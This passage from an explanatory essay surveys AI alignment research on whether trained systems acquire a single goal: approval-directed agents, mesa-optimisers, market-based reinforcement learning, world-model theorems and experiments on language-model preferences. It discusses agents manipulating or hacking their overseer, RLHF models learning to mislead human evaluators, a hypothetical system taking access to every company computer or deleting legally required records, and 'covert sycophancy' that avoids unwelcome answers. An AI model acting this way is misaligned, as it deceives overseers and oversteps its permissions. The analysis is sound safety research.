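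Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested this by raising the rewards to a high power, which makes the tail heavier but keeps the ranking the same. Under the KL penalty, the model's score on a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty, which punishes large increases in any one output's probability more heavily, the score usually rose and then levelled off. Quantilisation similarly caps how much more likely each action can become.

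A scale from 0 to 1, like the one Christiano suggests for his overseer, rules out enormous errors. But the ranking can still be wrong, and if an agent always takes the top-rated action, its choice depends only on the ranking.

None of these cases requires the system to pursue an outcome in the world. Searching for a maximum can therefore produce the bad choices people fear from an outcome maximiser, even when the system isn't one. An approval-directed agent that makes such a choice has no further reason to conceal it, defend it or build on it, unless those actions also get high ratings. The danger depends largely on how much a single action can do. The agent can't do much harm by deleting one file, but it can if each action is a complete plan for running the company.

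### Actions that change the overseer's mind

An overseer can also overrate an action because the action itself influences her, perhaps as soon as she looks at it. Christiano notes in *Abstract approval-direction* that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

He discussed a cruder version with a reader who thought an approval-directed agent would hack its overseer's mind to get a better rating. The agent can either do nothing or hack her, and hacking would change how she rates both options. For example, her ratings might be as follows.

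| Action | Rating by the overseer as she is | Rating by the overseer once hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hack her | 0 | 1 |

A system that maximises its next reward will hack the person rating it if hacking her earns a rating of 1 and doing nothing earns 0.8. Christiano's agent instead predicts how she will rate each action using its current beliefs about what state she will be in, and ignores the action's own effect on her. If it assigns probability p to her having been hacked, doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.8 × (1 − p) and hacking has an expected rating of p. It therefore hacks her only if p is more than about 44%.

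An agent that expects its overseer to be fine therefore leaves her alone, while one that expects to hack her does so, and either expectation is self-fulfilling. Christiano admitted that the rule by itself doesn't settle which will happen. He suggested defining the rating as what the overseer would say if the agent had not taken the action, and making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. This deals with actions that change the overseer when the agent carries them out, but not with actions that distort her judgement when she merely considers them, which she must do to rate them.

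Experiments show a milder form of distortion in ordinary training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised human evaluators' approval of language models' answers by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two versions of a question-answering task and by 14.3 points in programming, but barely increased the number of correct answers. Evaluators also made more mistakes when judging the models' answers after training than before. A model trained on a better reward gave more correct answers and misled people far less when it was wrong.

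Training strengthened whatever people approved of, and a convincing wrong answer gets the same approval as a right one, so this could happen without the models planning any deception. A more careful overseer would be harder to convince, but training would still favour the errors she missed.

### Ratings based on consequences

Outcomes can also return through an overseer who makes no mistakes. *Approval directed agents* advises her to give a higher rating to an action if she expects it to have better consequences. If she follows this advice exactly, her rating is

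V(*a*) = E[U(*w*)]

where both the utilities and the probabilities are hers. The action rule then becomes the outcome rule with her estimates in place of the machine's. If she thinks the file-tidying system could save more money with access to every computer in the company, it will try to get that access.

Scoring actions still differs from pursuing outcomes in two ways. First, the overseer holds the utility function, so the ratings change when she changes her mind, and the system has no reason to stop her unless she would approve of that. Second, she can consider things other than the stated goal. In Christiano's example, a user asks an AI to paint all the cars pink. An act-based agent would treat this request as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted, but would also care about side effects, such as the anger of a neighbour whose car is now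 pink.

A commenter complained that this only moves the difficulty of specifying human values elsewhere. Christiano agreed and said he wanted to move it into the system's predictions, because machines can learn to predict.

Yudkowsky's objection is about what they would learn. A system might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility. This summary could fit nearly all the ratings even if its values, probabilities or decision theory were slightly wrong. For example, the file-tidying system might learn that its overseer approves of whatever saves the most money. If nobody has ever proposed deleting records the company must keep by law, this summary predicts her past ratings as well as one that includes her respect for the law. A search for the highest-rated action could then find exactly the cases where the two summaries differ.

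Christiano had thought that predicting users would approve of being killed was an obvious mistake, although he wondered whether it seems obvious only because we are humans predicting humans. Today's language models can easily predict that people would object to being killed, so he was right about this case. The legal records are a harder test because the system has to notice that its evidence doesn't settle the matter and then ask.

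Christiano said the question of which judgements a machine would find hard to learn was empirical. Yudkowsky worried that the answer would come too late. A small system might seem to learn a concept perfectly because its test problems resemble its training problems, and if it failed, optimists could say that a better predictor would succeed. The reward-model experiments give his worry some support, since a score that works well under light optimisation can fail under stronger optimisation. But they also show that researchers can study such failures before the stakes are high, at least when they have a better standard to compare the score with.

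### Competing with systems trained on results

An agent that takes only actions its overseer can appreciate gives up any benefits she cannot foresee. The model of 1,000 actions gives a rough idea of the loss. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in her ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the chosen action is worth about 3.24/√(1 + σ²) on average.

| Standard deviation of the errors in her ratings | Average true value of the chosen action |
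|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 |

A rival system that learns from results can reduce its errors with every attempt. If the overseer's errors are large and the rival's become small, the rival's owners could get twice as much value from the same options. A company losing to such a rival would be tempted to let its overseer see the results before she gave her ratings. Her ratings would then largely reflect outcomes, so the company would be training its system on results without having decided to change its design.

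Christiano's main answer is to have the overseer rate smaller steps. He points out that a system made of approval-directed parts can reach decisions too subtle for her to understand as a whole, and he regards this as an advantage because it would let the system see further than she does. But she then can't check the whole decision, so its quality depends on approved steps adding up to approved behaviour, and one of his main worries was that they might not.

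Systems trained on results also make errors, because the results developers can measure are usually proxies. In DeepMind's programming experiment, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher reward but wrote worse code. The same thing can happen when a company trains a system on sales or user ratings. When results take years to appear, as with advice on a city's transport plan, there may be little to train on, and a careful overseer's forecast could be the best score available. So competition should push developers towards training on outcomes most strongly when results are quick, easy to measure and hard to fake. Games are the clearest example, and some kinds of trading come close.

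### What each route needs

The routes rely on different conditions, so a designer would need a separate defence against each.

| Route | What it needs | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal calculations | The system chooses steps by their effect on the final rating, and can find actions the overseer overrates | Ratings that take account of what each step is for |
| Search for a maximum | Errors with heavy tails, or larger errors for bad actions, and enough options to find them | A limit on the search, or on what one action can do |
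| Distorted judgement | The overseer can be influenced by an action she is rating | Ratings from people the action can't influence, or a reliable check on their accuracy |
| Ratings based on consequences | The overseer rates only by expected results, or the system learns to predict her as if she did | Ratings that also reflect other standards, and a system that asks when its evidence is unclear |
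| Competition | Training on results works much better than the overseer's forecasts, and developers can't afford the difference | Better forecasts, or an agreement among competitors to accept the cost |

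## How a single goal could arise from heuristic parts

A system could also come to pursue one kind of outcome because its separate habits start to work together. Shard theory has no account yet of when this would happen, but other researchers have suggested several ways it could. Training might adjust every part of the system using the same score, the parts might trade or bargain with each other, or the system might reflect on its values and merge them. Some theorists start instead from a system's abilities and ask what it must contain to be good at a wide range of tasks.

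### Adjusting every part by one score

Training adjusts all the weights in a neural network at once, using backpropagation to work out how each one affects a score. Suppose the file-tidying system waits before deleting a file, and two of its parts determine how long. The first multiplies a measure of the file's importance, x, by a weight w₁. The second multiplies the result by w₂, so the wait is w₁·w₂·x days. With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the system waits 6 days. If 8 days would have been best and the score S is minus the squared error, then S = −(6 − 8)² = −4.

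The training program works backwards from this score. Lengthening the wait slightly would raise S at a rate of 4 per day. Raising w₁ lengthens the wait at a rate of 3, and raising w₂ lengthens it at a rate of 2, so

∂S/∂w₁ = 4 × 3 = 12

∂S/∂w₂ = 4 × 2 = 8

If the program changes each weight by 0.01 times its result, the weights become 2.12 and 3.08. The wait rises to about 6.5 days, and the score to about −2.2.

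The change to each part depends on the other part's weight, so over many examples the parts become adjusted to each other. Yudkowsky similarly said that small adjustments throughout a cat's brain make the cat better at catching mice. But the training program calculates S, not the parts, and once training ends the system only multiplies numbers.

Credit assignment therefore explains how parts can cooperate without having a goal, but the cooperation is reliable only in situations like those in training. For example, if every training file came from the accounts department, the two parts may set bad waiting times for the design team's files.

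### Optimisers inside a trained system

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training might also produce a part that does have a goal. A system can be optimised for a purpose without optimising for anything itself. Training gives an image classifier a low error rate, for example, but the classifier doesn't usually search for ways to lower its error. If a trained network does run a search of its own, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and the learning algorithm that produced it the *base optimiser*.

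Training might produce a heuristic or a planner depending on the task, as mazes illustrate. The alignment researcher Alex Altair notes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that if a maze has no loops, a program can always solve it by following the left wall. Training on such mazes could produce a wall-follower, which has no need to plan. If the mazes have loops and moving obstacles, a network that compares possible routes may do better.

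A network that compares routes needs some standard for choosing between them, which might not be the one the designer intended. For example, if every maze in training has a green door at the exit, the network might learn to look for green doors, just as Turner's robot might learn to reach red objects. In a new maze with a red door at the exit and a green door elsewhere, it might plan an efficient route to the green door. The wall-follower would still find the exit if the new maze had no loops.

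Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask when trained systems will be optimisers, and what objectives those optimisers will have. The second question includes *inner alignment*, the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's objective match the base optimiser's, such as a high score in training. Safety properties of the base optimiser may not carry over to the mesa-optimiser.

The argument shows that an internal optimiser is possible, but not that one is likely in any particular network. An internal optimiser doesn't by itself give the whole system a single goal. The file-tidying system might contain a search for the fastest way to scan a disk, and use it both for nightly clean-ups and for finding employees' lost files. The system would have a single goal only if one internal objective came to control the other parts.

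### Components that buy and sell

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, compare ordinary training to a command economy, because one central objective determines every adjustment. They studied a market instead. At each step, the components of a system bid for the right to act. The winner pays for the current state, changes it into a new state, and sells that to the next winner. With r for the reward from the environment and γ for the discount factor, the winner's profit is

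r + γ × (payment from the next winner) − (price it paid)

The components bid in a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder that knows what winning is worth to it does best by bidding exactly that amount. If winning is worth 10 and the best rival bid is 4, the bidder gains 6 whether it bids 10 or 8, but it would lose by bidding 3. Bidding 15 instead of 10 would change the result only if the best rival bid were between 10 and 15, and the bidder would then pay more than winning is worth.

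Suppose the file-tidying system has two steps to free space, gets a reward of 1 for each gigabyte it frees, and doesn't discount later rewards. In the first step, a scanner can list duplicate files, which frees nothing by itself, or a log deleter can free 5 gigabytes and end the job. If the scanner acts, a duplicate remover can then use the list to free 10 gigabytes, or a trimmer can free 4. The best plan is to use the scanner and then the duplicate remover.

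In the second step, the remover bids 10 and the trimmer bids 4, so the remover wins and pays 4. If the scanner receives only that 4, it bids 4 in the first step and loses to the log deleter, which bids 5. The system then frees 5 gigabytes when it could have freed 10, even though every component bid what winning was worth to it.

Paying the scanner the remover's full bid of 10 would fix this example but cause another problem. The remover would still pay only 4, so it could bid 1,000 at no extra cost to itself, and the scanner would then value its list at 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

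Their solution is to give every component a duplicate with the same abilities. The remover's duplicate also bids 10, so whichever wins pays 10.

| Arrangement | Remover pays | Scanner receives | First step goes to | Space freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicates, seller gets the price paid | 4 | 4 | Log deleter | 5 |
| No duplicates, seller gets the highest bid | 4 | 10, or whatever the remover bids | Scanner | 10, but open to bubbles |
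| Duplicates | 10 | 10 | Scanner | 10 |

With duplicates, competition makes the scanner pay 10 as well, so both winners make zero profit and the full value of the last step passes back to the first.

Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A component's *Q-value* in a state is the total reward the system can expect if that component acts now and the best components act afterwards. In a market with duplicates, every component bidding its Q-value is a Nash equilibrium, so no component can gain by changing only its own bids. The component that is best for the whole system in each state then wins the auction, although each component bids only to increase its own profit.

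Bad equilibria can also exist. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither would gain by changing its bid. Duplicates add competition that makes this less likely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that components will learn the right bids.

Duplicates helped in the experiments. In one test, the system had to cross a row of six states with a reward only at the far end. Systems without duplicates failed to learn to walk straight there, and the version that needed the least experience to learn had duplicates and paid each seller exactly what the buyer paid. In another test, the components were ready-made skills for moving between two rooms. When the researchers moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing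 among the same skills. Fewer of the market's weights changed, possibly because each component learned from its own sales.

The idea is much older than this proof. In the 1980s John Holland designed a system in which rules bid to act and paid the rules that had acted before them. In 1996 Eric Baum observed that the best bid for a component is its Q-value and built a system called Hayek, which added new components and removed any that ran out of money. Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that such bidding also maximises the reward of the whole system.

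The market comes closer than backpropagation to giving a system a goal it represents. Honest bids together form an estimate of how good every state is, although no single component holds the whole estimate. But the goal comes from the designer's reward, and the components only maximise profit. If keeping files safe earns nothing, the market will not favour it. A shard that pursues juice for its own sake would not fit this model, because it might accept a loss to get the juice.

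### Combining parts that want different things

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members care about different outcomes. It has three conditions:

1. Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each has a utility function Uᵢ.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so it has a utility function U.
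3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that, for some fixed weights aᵢ and a constant b,

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

If the group also prefers an option whenever some member prefers it and no member objects, we can choose positive weights.

Suppose one part of the file-tidying system values free space and another values keeping files. Deleting a folder has a utility of 1 for the first part and 0 for the second, keeping it has 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and compressing it has 0.5 for each. A coin toss between deleting and keeping also gives each part an expected utility of 0.5, so both parts are indifferent between the toss and compression, and the group must be too. If the group gives deleting a utility of 3 and keeping 1, the toss is worth 2 to it, so compression must be as well. A weighted sum of the parts' utilities, with weights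 of 3 and 1, gives the same answer. The general proof extends this reasoning to every lottery.

The second condition already requires the group to be an expected utility maximiser. Harsanyi's theorem therefore describes the form a group's single goal must take if it has one, but doesn't show that a group of drives will acquire one. The argument about contracts between subagents is an attempt to show that it will.

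Harsanyi's result also requires the members to agree about probabilities. Suppose two parts can bet an hour of processor time on whether a disk will fail, and each assigns itself an 80% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 hours, so both prefer to bet. But if the group weights them equally and uses any single probability, one part's expected gain cancels the other's expected loss, so the group is indifferent to a bet that both parts prefer.

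Ngo argued in 2025 that combining agents into a single expected utility maximiser is too inflexible. Fairness is one difficulty. Suppose a machine has two parts and one spare hour each night, which is worth 1 to whichever part gets it. If the parts' utilities are weighted 1.01 and 1, the weighted sum is highest when the first part gets the hour every night. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same whether the parts take turns or one always gets the hour, so the group has no reason to prefer taking turns, even though the parts might cooperate only on those terms. If the parts report their own utilities, each also has a reason to exaggerate.

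His alternative is *coalitional agency*, in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents that decide by a procedure such as an auction or a vote. A good procedure gives members reasons to be honest about what they want, as the Vickrey auction does. The coalition can then act as one agent in many situations without a fixed set of weights.

This fits real organisations better than a weighted sum does, but it is a research direction and doesn't yet make definite predictions about AI. Voting also has known limits. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a vote can have three or more results and doesn't involve chance, either one member always decides or some member will sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as Bales's example of the company board shows. So a system could be a stable coalition and still have no single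 goal.

### Treating narrow values as cases of a broader one

Unlike a bargain, *value systematisation*, another of Ngo's ideas, changes the values themselves. An agent comes to treat its existing values as examples of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who cares about particular people's welfare might become a utilitarian and try to maximise everyone's welfare.

Suppose the file-tidying system has learned to protect wedding photographs, unfinished reports and tax records. It might notice that people are usually upset to lose any of these, and adopt the broader value of keeping whatever people would miss. This value also covers new kinds of file, such as a recording of a child's first words. It gives the system a goal to plan for, and the system might then make backups that none of its earlier habits required.

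But people may not miss a tax record until an inspector asks for it. The system will keep tax records if it treats protecting them as a separate value, but may delete them if it now treats that rule as a rough way of keeping what people would miss. So the broader value can cause harm even though it summarises the old ones well.

A preference for simplicity might take this process only part of the way. Suppose the system has 40 narrow rules, each needing 10 units of memory, for a total of 400. One broad value needs 50 units and covers all but six of the rules. Keeping those six as exceptions brings the total to 110, which is most of the possible saving, and the system gives up nothing it cares about. Dropping them would save another 60 units, but the system would have to abandon six of its values, and by its present values that loss could outweigh the saving.

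People differ on this last step. Some accept a moral theory's conclusions even when they find them repugnant, while others take a repugnant conclusion as evidence against the theory. A scientist who simplifies a theory can check it against new observations, but an agent simplifying its values may have nothing similar to check them against. Value systematisation is a plausible account of how heuristics could become a broad goal, and it addresses the gap that Ngo criticised in shard theory. But we can't yet use it to predict which agents will end up with a single goal, or what that goal will be.

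### What competent agents must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assumed only that an agent is good at many tasks, and proved that its policy must then contain an accurate *world model*, meaning the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action.

In this setting, the agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. Goals can have several steps and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

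The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 70% of the time, and the robot is given a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left button and then grip successfully at most *k* times in ten, or press a right button and then succeed more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, the right button gives a 65% chance of achieving the goal. When *k* is 7, the left button gives a 62% chance. A robot that chooses well will therefore switch from the right button to the left as *k* goes from 6 to 7, which shows that its grip works about 70% of the time. Anyone who can set goals for the robot and watch its first move can work out this rate without looking inside it.

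If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07. If the agent's failure rate, δ, rises to 0.5, the limit rises only to about 0.09. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must know a good deal about its environment.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same n and δ as in the first case, the possible error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could meet the conditions and still behave as if the event could never happen. In the first file-deletion example, the right decision depended on whether the risk was above or below 0.2%, and a competent agent might not know which it was.

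The theorem also has an exception for agents that are good only at goals they must achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. An approval-directed agent may not qualify for this exception, because although it seeks a rating only for its present action, it has to predict an overseer who thinks about consequences.

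The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still fairly accurate, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

None of this shows that a competent agent has a single utility function. The researchers supply the goals, and the same agent pursues different goals in different tests. A world model is useful for almost any purpose, so finding one is little evidence of what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. Richens and colleagues also assume none of the preference axioms that coherence arguments rely on. They describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and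 their method recovers a world model from a policy and its goals.

### Results from 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments the agent can't fully observe. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, though the result for random choices requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering only two alternatives are enough to reveal the model, so the agent can be less general than the original theorem assumed.

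In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure. He also proves that an agent must remember differences in its past that affect the right choice now. For example, suppose an employee tells the file-tidying system that a project is over. Last week, a manager said either that auditors would need the project's files or that they wouldn't. The system must bet on whether anyone will ask for the files, and the right bet is 90% likely to succeed in either case. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it can average only 50% across them, which is about 44% below the best possible result. A system with a much lower failure rate on such pairs must therefore remember what the manager said.

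Nayebi emphasises that the structure an agent needs depends on the tests. An agent doesn't have to remember a difference that never affects its score, but it must keep track of which regime it is in if its tasks come from several regimes that call for opposite bets. This supports the heuristics view as much as the case for a single goal, because a system whose drives depend on the task also has to know which task it is doing. Nayebi also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember nothing unnecessary, will draw the same distinctions between histories, though they could still want different things even if they agreed on every fact.

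*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) suggests that an agent may not need many goals to learn a world model. Its method recovers the world model from the agent's choices and its Q-values, which are the returns the agent expects from each action. Q-values contain information about where actions lead, because the value of an action depends on the value of the state that follows. In a simulated robot arm trained on four goals, the Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the world model recovered from them had an error of 0.00012. One goal was enough in a simple world of four rooms where actions had predictable results. So an accurate world model isn't good evidence that an agent can pursue many goals, let alone that it has combined them into one.

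### Does good behaviour imply an agent inside?

Altair asks a broader question than these theorems answer, which is whether a system that reliably steers the world towards certain results has the internal structure of an agent. His working definition of that structure has three parts. A planning module proposes actions and uses a world model to predict their results, and a representation of values picks the best result. An expected utility maximiser has this structure, but so do many systems that only roughly resemble one.

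A *look-up table* is the obvious counterexample. It lists an action for every possible series of observations, so it could copy an excellent agent's behaviour without planning. But with two possible observations at each step, a table covering 30 steps needs more than two billion rows. Altair therefore suggests considering only systems with a short enough description. Another option is to test systems in more environments, where a table would eventually have no matching row.

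Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a system must have, based on its size, how long it has run and how well it has done. Nobody has defined "amount of agent structure", so in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* he says the idea isn't yet even a conjecture. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki article, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair would find a disproof just as exciting, because he expects an answer either way to make him less confused about agents.

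The world-model theorems bear on the first of his three parts, but they establish less than he asks for. They apply to any policy that performs well enough, however it works inside. A giant look-up table that made the right bets would therefore "contain" a world model in this sense, because someone could recover the probabilities from its answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

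The third part, a representation of values, matters most to whether a system has a single goal, but none of these results proves that a capable system has such a representation. Altair suggests measuring performance by expected utility, but warns that this test might not select only utility maximisers. Many systems might score well without having consistent preferences, and others might pursue a different utility function that happens to give similar results in the test.

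## What tests of trained AI systems show

Researchers have looked for evidence in existing systems of whether training gives a system a single goal. They have asked language models to choose between outcomes, measured how hard the models work, checked whether their mistakes all point the same way, and looked for signs of values in their internal activity. The results support different views, partly because "coherent" and "goal" mean different things in different tests.

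### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

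They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to these probabilities. It gives each outcome x a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with an average of μ(x) and a spread of σ(x), and predicts that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time. No set of averages could fit a model with consistently circular preferences, so a good fit is evidence against them.

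The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with 25% if a coin toss settled every pair.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. This held even when they had to judge the odds themselves, as when the gamble was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the prizes were particular candidates winning. Another test used starting situations that could lead to a good or bad ending. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 7. Larger models followed this pattern more closely, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

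These results support the forecast that training pushes systems towards expected utility even when nobody intends it. They are weaker evidence for completeness, the condition that Thornley thinks capable agents could do without, because the method can misrepresent a gap in someone's preferences as a very noisy utility. The owner in the earlier example prefers an egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either and a wedding album. If she has to choose, she might pick the album half the time. The Thurstonian model can fit her choices by giving the egg with the dollar an average utility of 1 and the egg alone an average of 0, each with a spread of 0.3, and the album an average of 0.5 with a spread of 10. It then predicts that she takes the egg with the dollar over the egg alone 99% of the time, and that her choices involving the album are nearly even.

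Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence that larger models choose more decisively, which suggests that there are fewer pairs of options these models can't rank. But when the only allowed answers are "A" and "B", a model can't indicate that it is unable to rank the options.

### Changing the question

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. How well the two agree depends on which answers researchers allow. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models give neutral answers to the general questions, weak preferences dropped out and the remaining ranking agreed much better with forced choices in the scenarios. When models could also be neutral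 in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and agreement fell to around zero or below.

A fitted ranking can also conflict with a model's answers to direct questions. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that if the same model is asked outright whether it values one country's people above another's, its answer may be no. The choices alone don't show whether the model has a hidden value or has no settled view and answers each kind of question differently.

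Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested numerical judgements instead of rankings. For example, a language model that estimates a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should also say that the customer would need $10 to accept the clock in place of the lamp. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions.

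These judgements were about another person's preferences, so they don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results about the models' own preferences. They may be more relevant to Christiano's proposal, because an approval-directed agent has to predict someone else's ratings. If its predictions depend on how it words the question, it could rate the same action differently at two points in one task.

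### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that says it would prefer a parrot never has to look after one. In experiments by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, models had to do what they chose. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20. In the others, it chose which of two questions to answer, or which of two professional tasks to start. (The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, but the models didn't know this when they chose.)

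Models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that called for the kind of writing models produce when they can choose any topic.

The models avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking wouldn't want to hear. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids giving bad news without saying anything false.

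More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes. However, several models strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. Wang and colleagues removed this bias when they calculated how strong each preference was, so the models' actual choices were less steady than the calculated preferences. Wang and colleagues also mention another study from the same year that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

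The models here mostly ranked actions. A model that likes explaining concepts may not care whether anyone else explains them, just as the twitch bot wants to twitch but doesn't want a world full of twitching. A stable ranking of tasks could come from a utility function over outcomes, or from habits that make a model more likely to choose some tasks than others. Habits fit some of the details well. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so it is hard to see how an aversion to it would serve the goal of training, but shard theory predicts that training will leave behind drives nobody intended.

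### When a better prize makes no difference

A system that maximises expected utility should work harder for outcomes it values more. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning a prize from 50% to 70% but lowers its utility by 1 unit. If the prize is worth 10 units, the effort raises expected utility by 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If the prize is worth 2, the effort lowers expected utility by 0.6, so the system should not make it.

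Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this difference in seven language models. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies. The rankings were very consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, each piece was an entry in a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

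| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the entry with the change |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high in place of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" when describing the model | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome in place of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best. The last suggests that what their work would fund had some influence on them, although developers had probably trained them to oppose the harmful causes.

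So a model can rank outcomes consistently without treating them as something to work for. This seriously weakens the case for taking a fitted utility function as evidence of a goal. It doesn't show that models never act on their rankings, because a sponsor's promise in a prompt may not be very convincing, and a preference could affect things other than the quality of an essay.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite result. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still stating a preference. Zhou and Ackerman's test comes closer to measuring what matters for safety, which is whether the preference changes how a system does other work.

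### How well a goal predicts a decision

Another approach starts from what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises some utility function than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The prediction for each move d is

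P(d) = exp[β·U(d)] / Σ exp[β·U(d′)]

where the sum covers both possible moves, and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0, the prediction is a coin toss. As β grows, it approaches certainty that the mouse will go to the cheese. We choose the β that predicts the mouse best, which here is ln 2. The formula then gives a weight of 2 to moving towards the cheese and ½ to moving away, so it correctly predicts 80% and 20%.

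The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probability we gave to the move it actually made, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Always running away is just as unlikely to happen by accident as always going to the cheese.

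If we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the utility function that best predicts its behaviour, and use the accuracy of those predictions to measure how goal-directed the system is. Shah's construction would make this measure uninformative, because a utility function over actions can fit any predictable behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on features of the world that the researcher selects, such as whether the mouse has the cheese. The score therefore depends heavily on that selection, and a low score may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong features. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would also be uninformative, because the text is its action.

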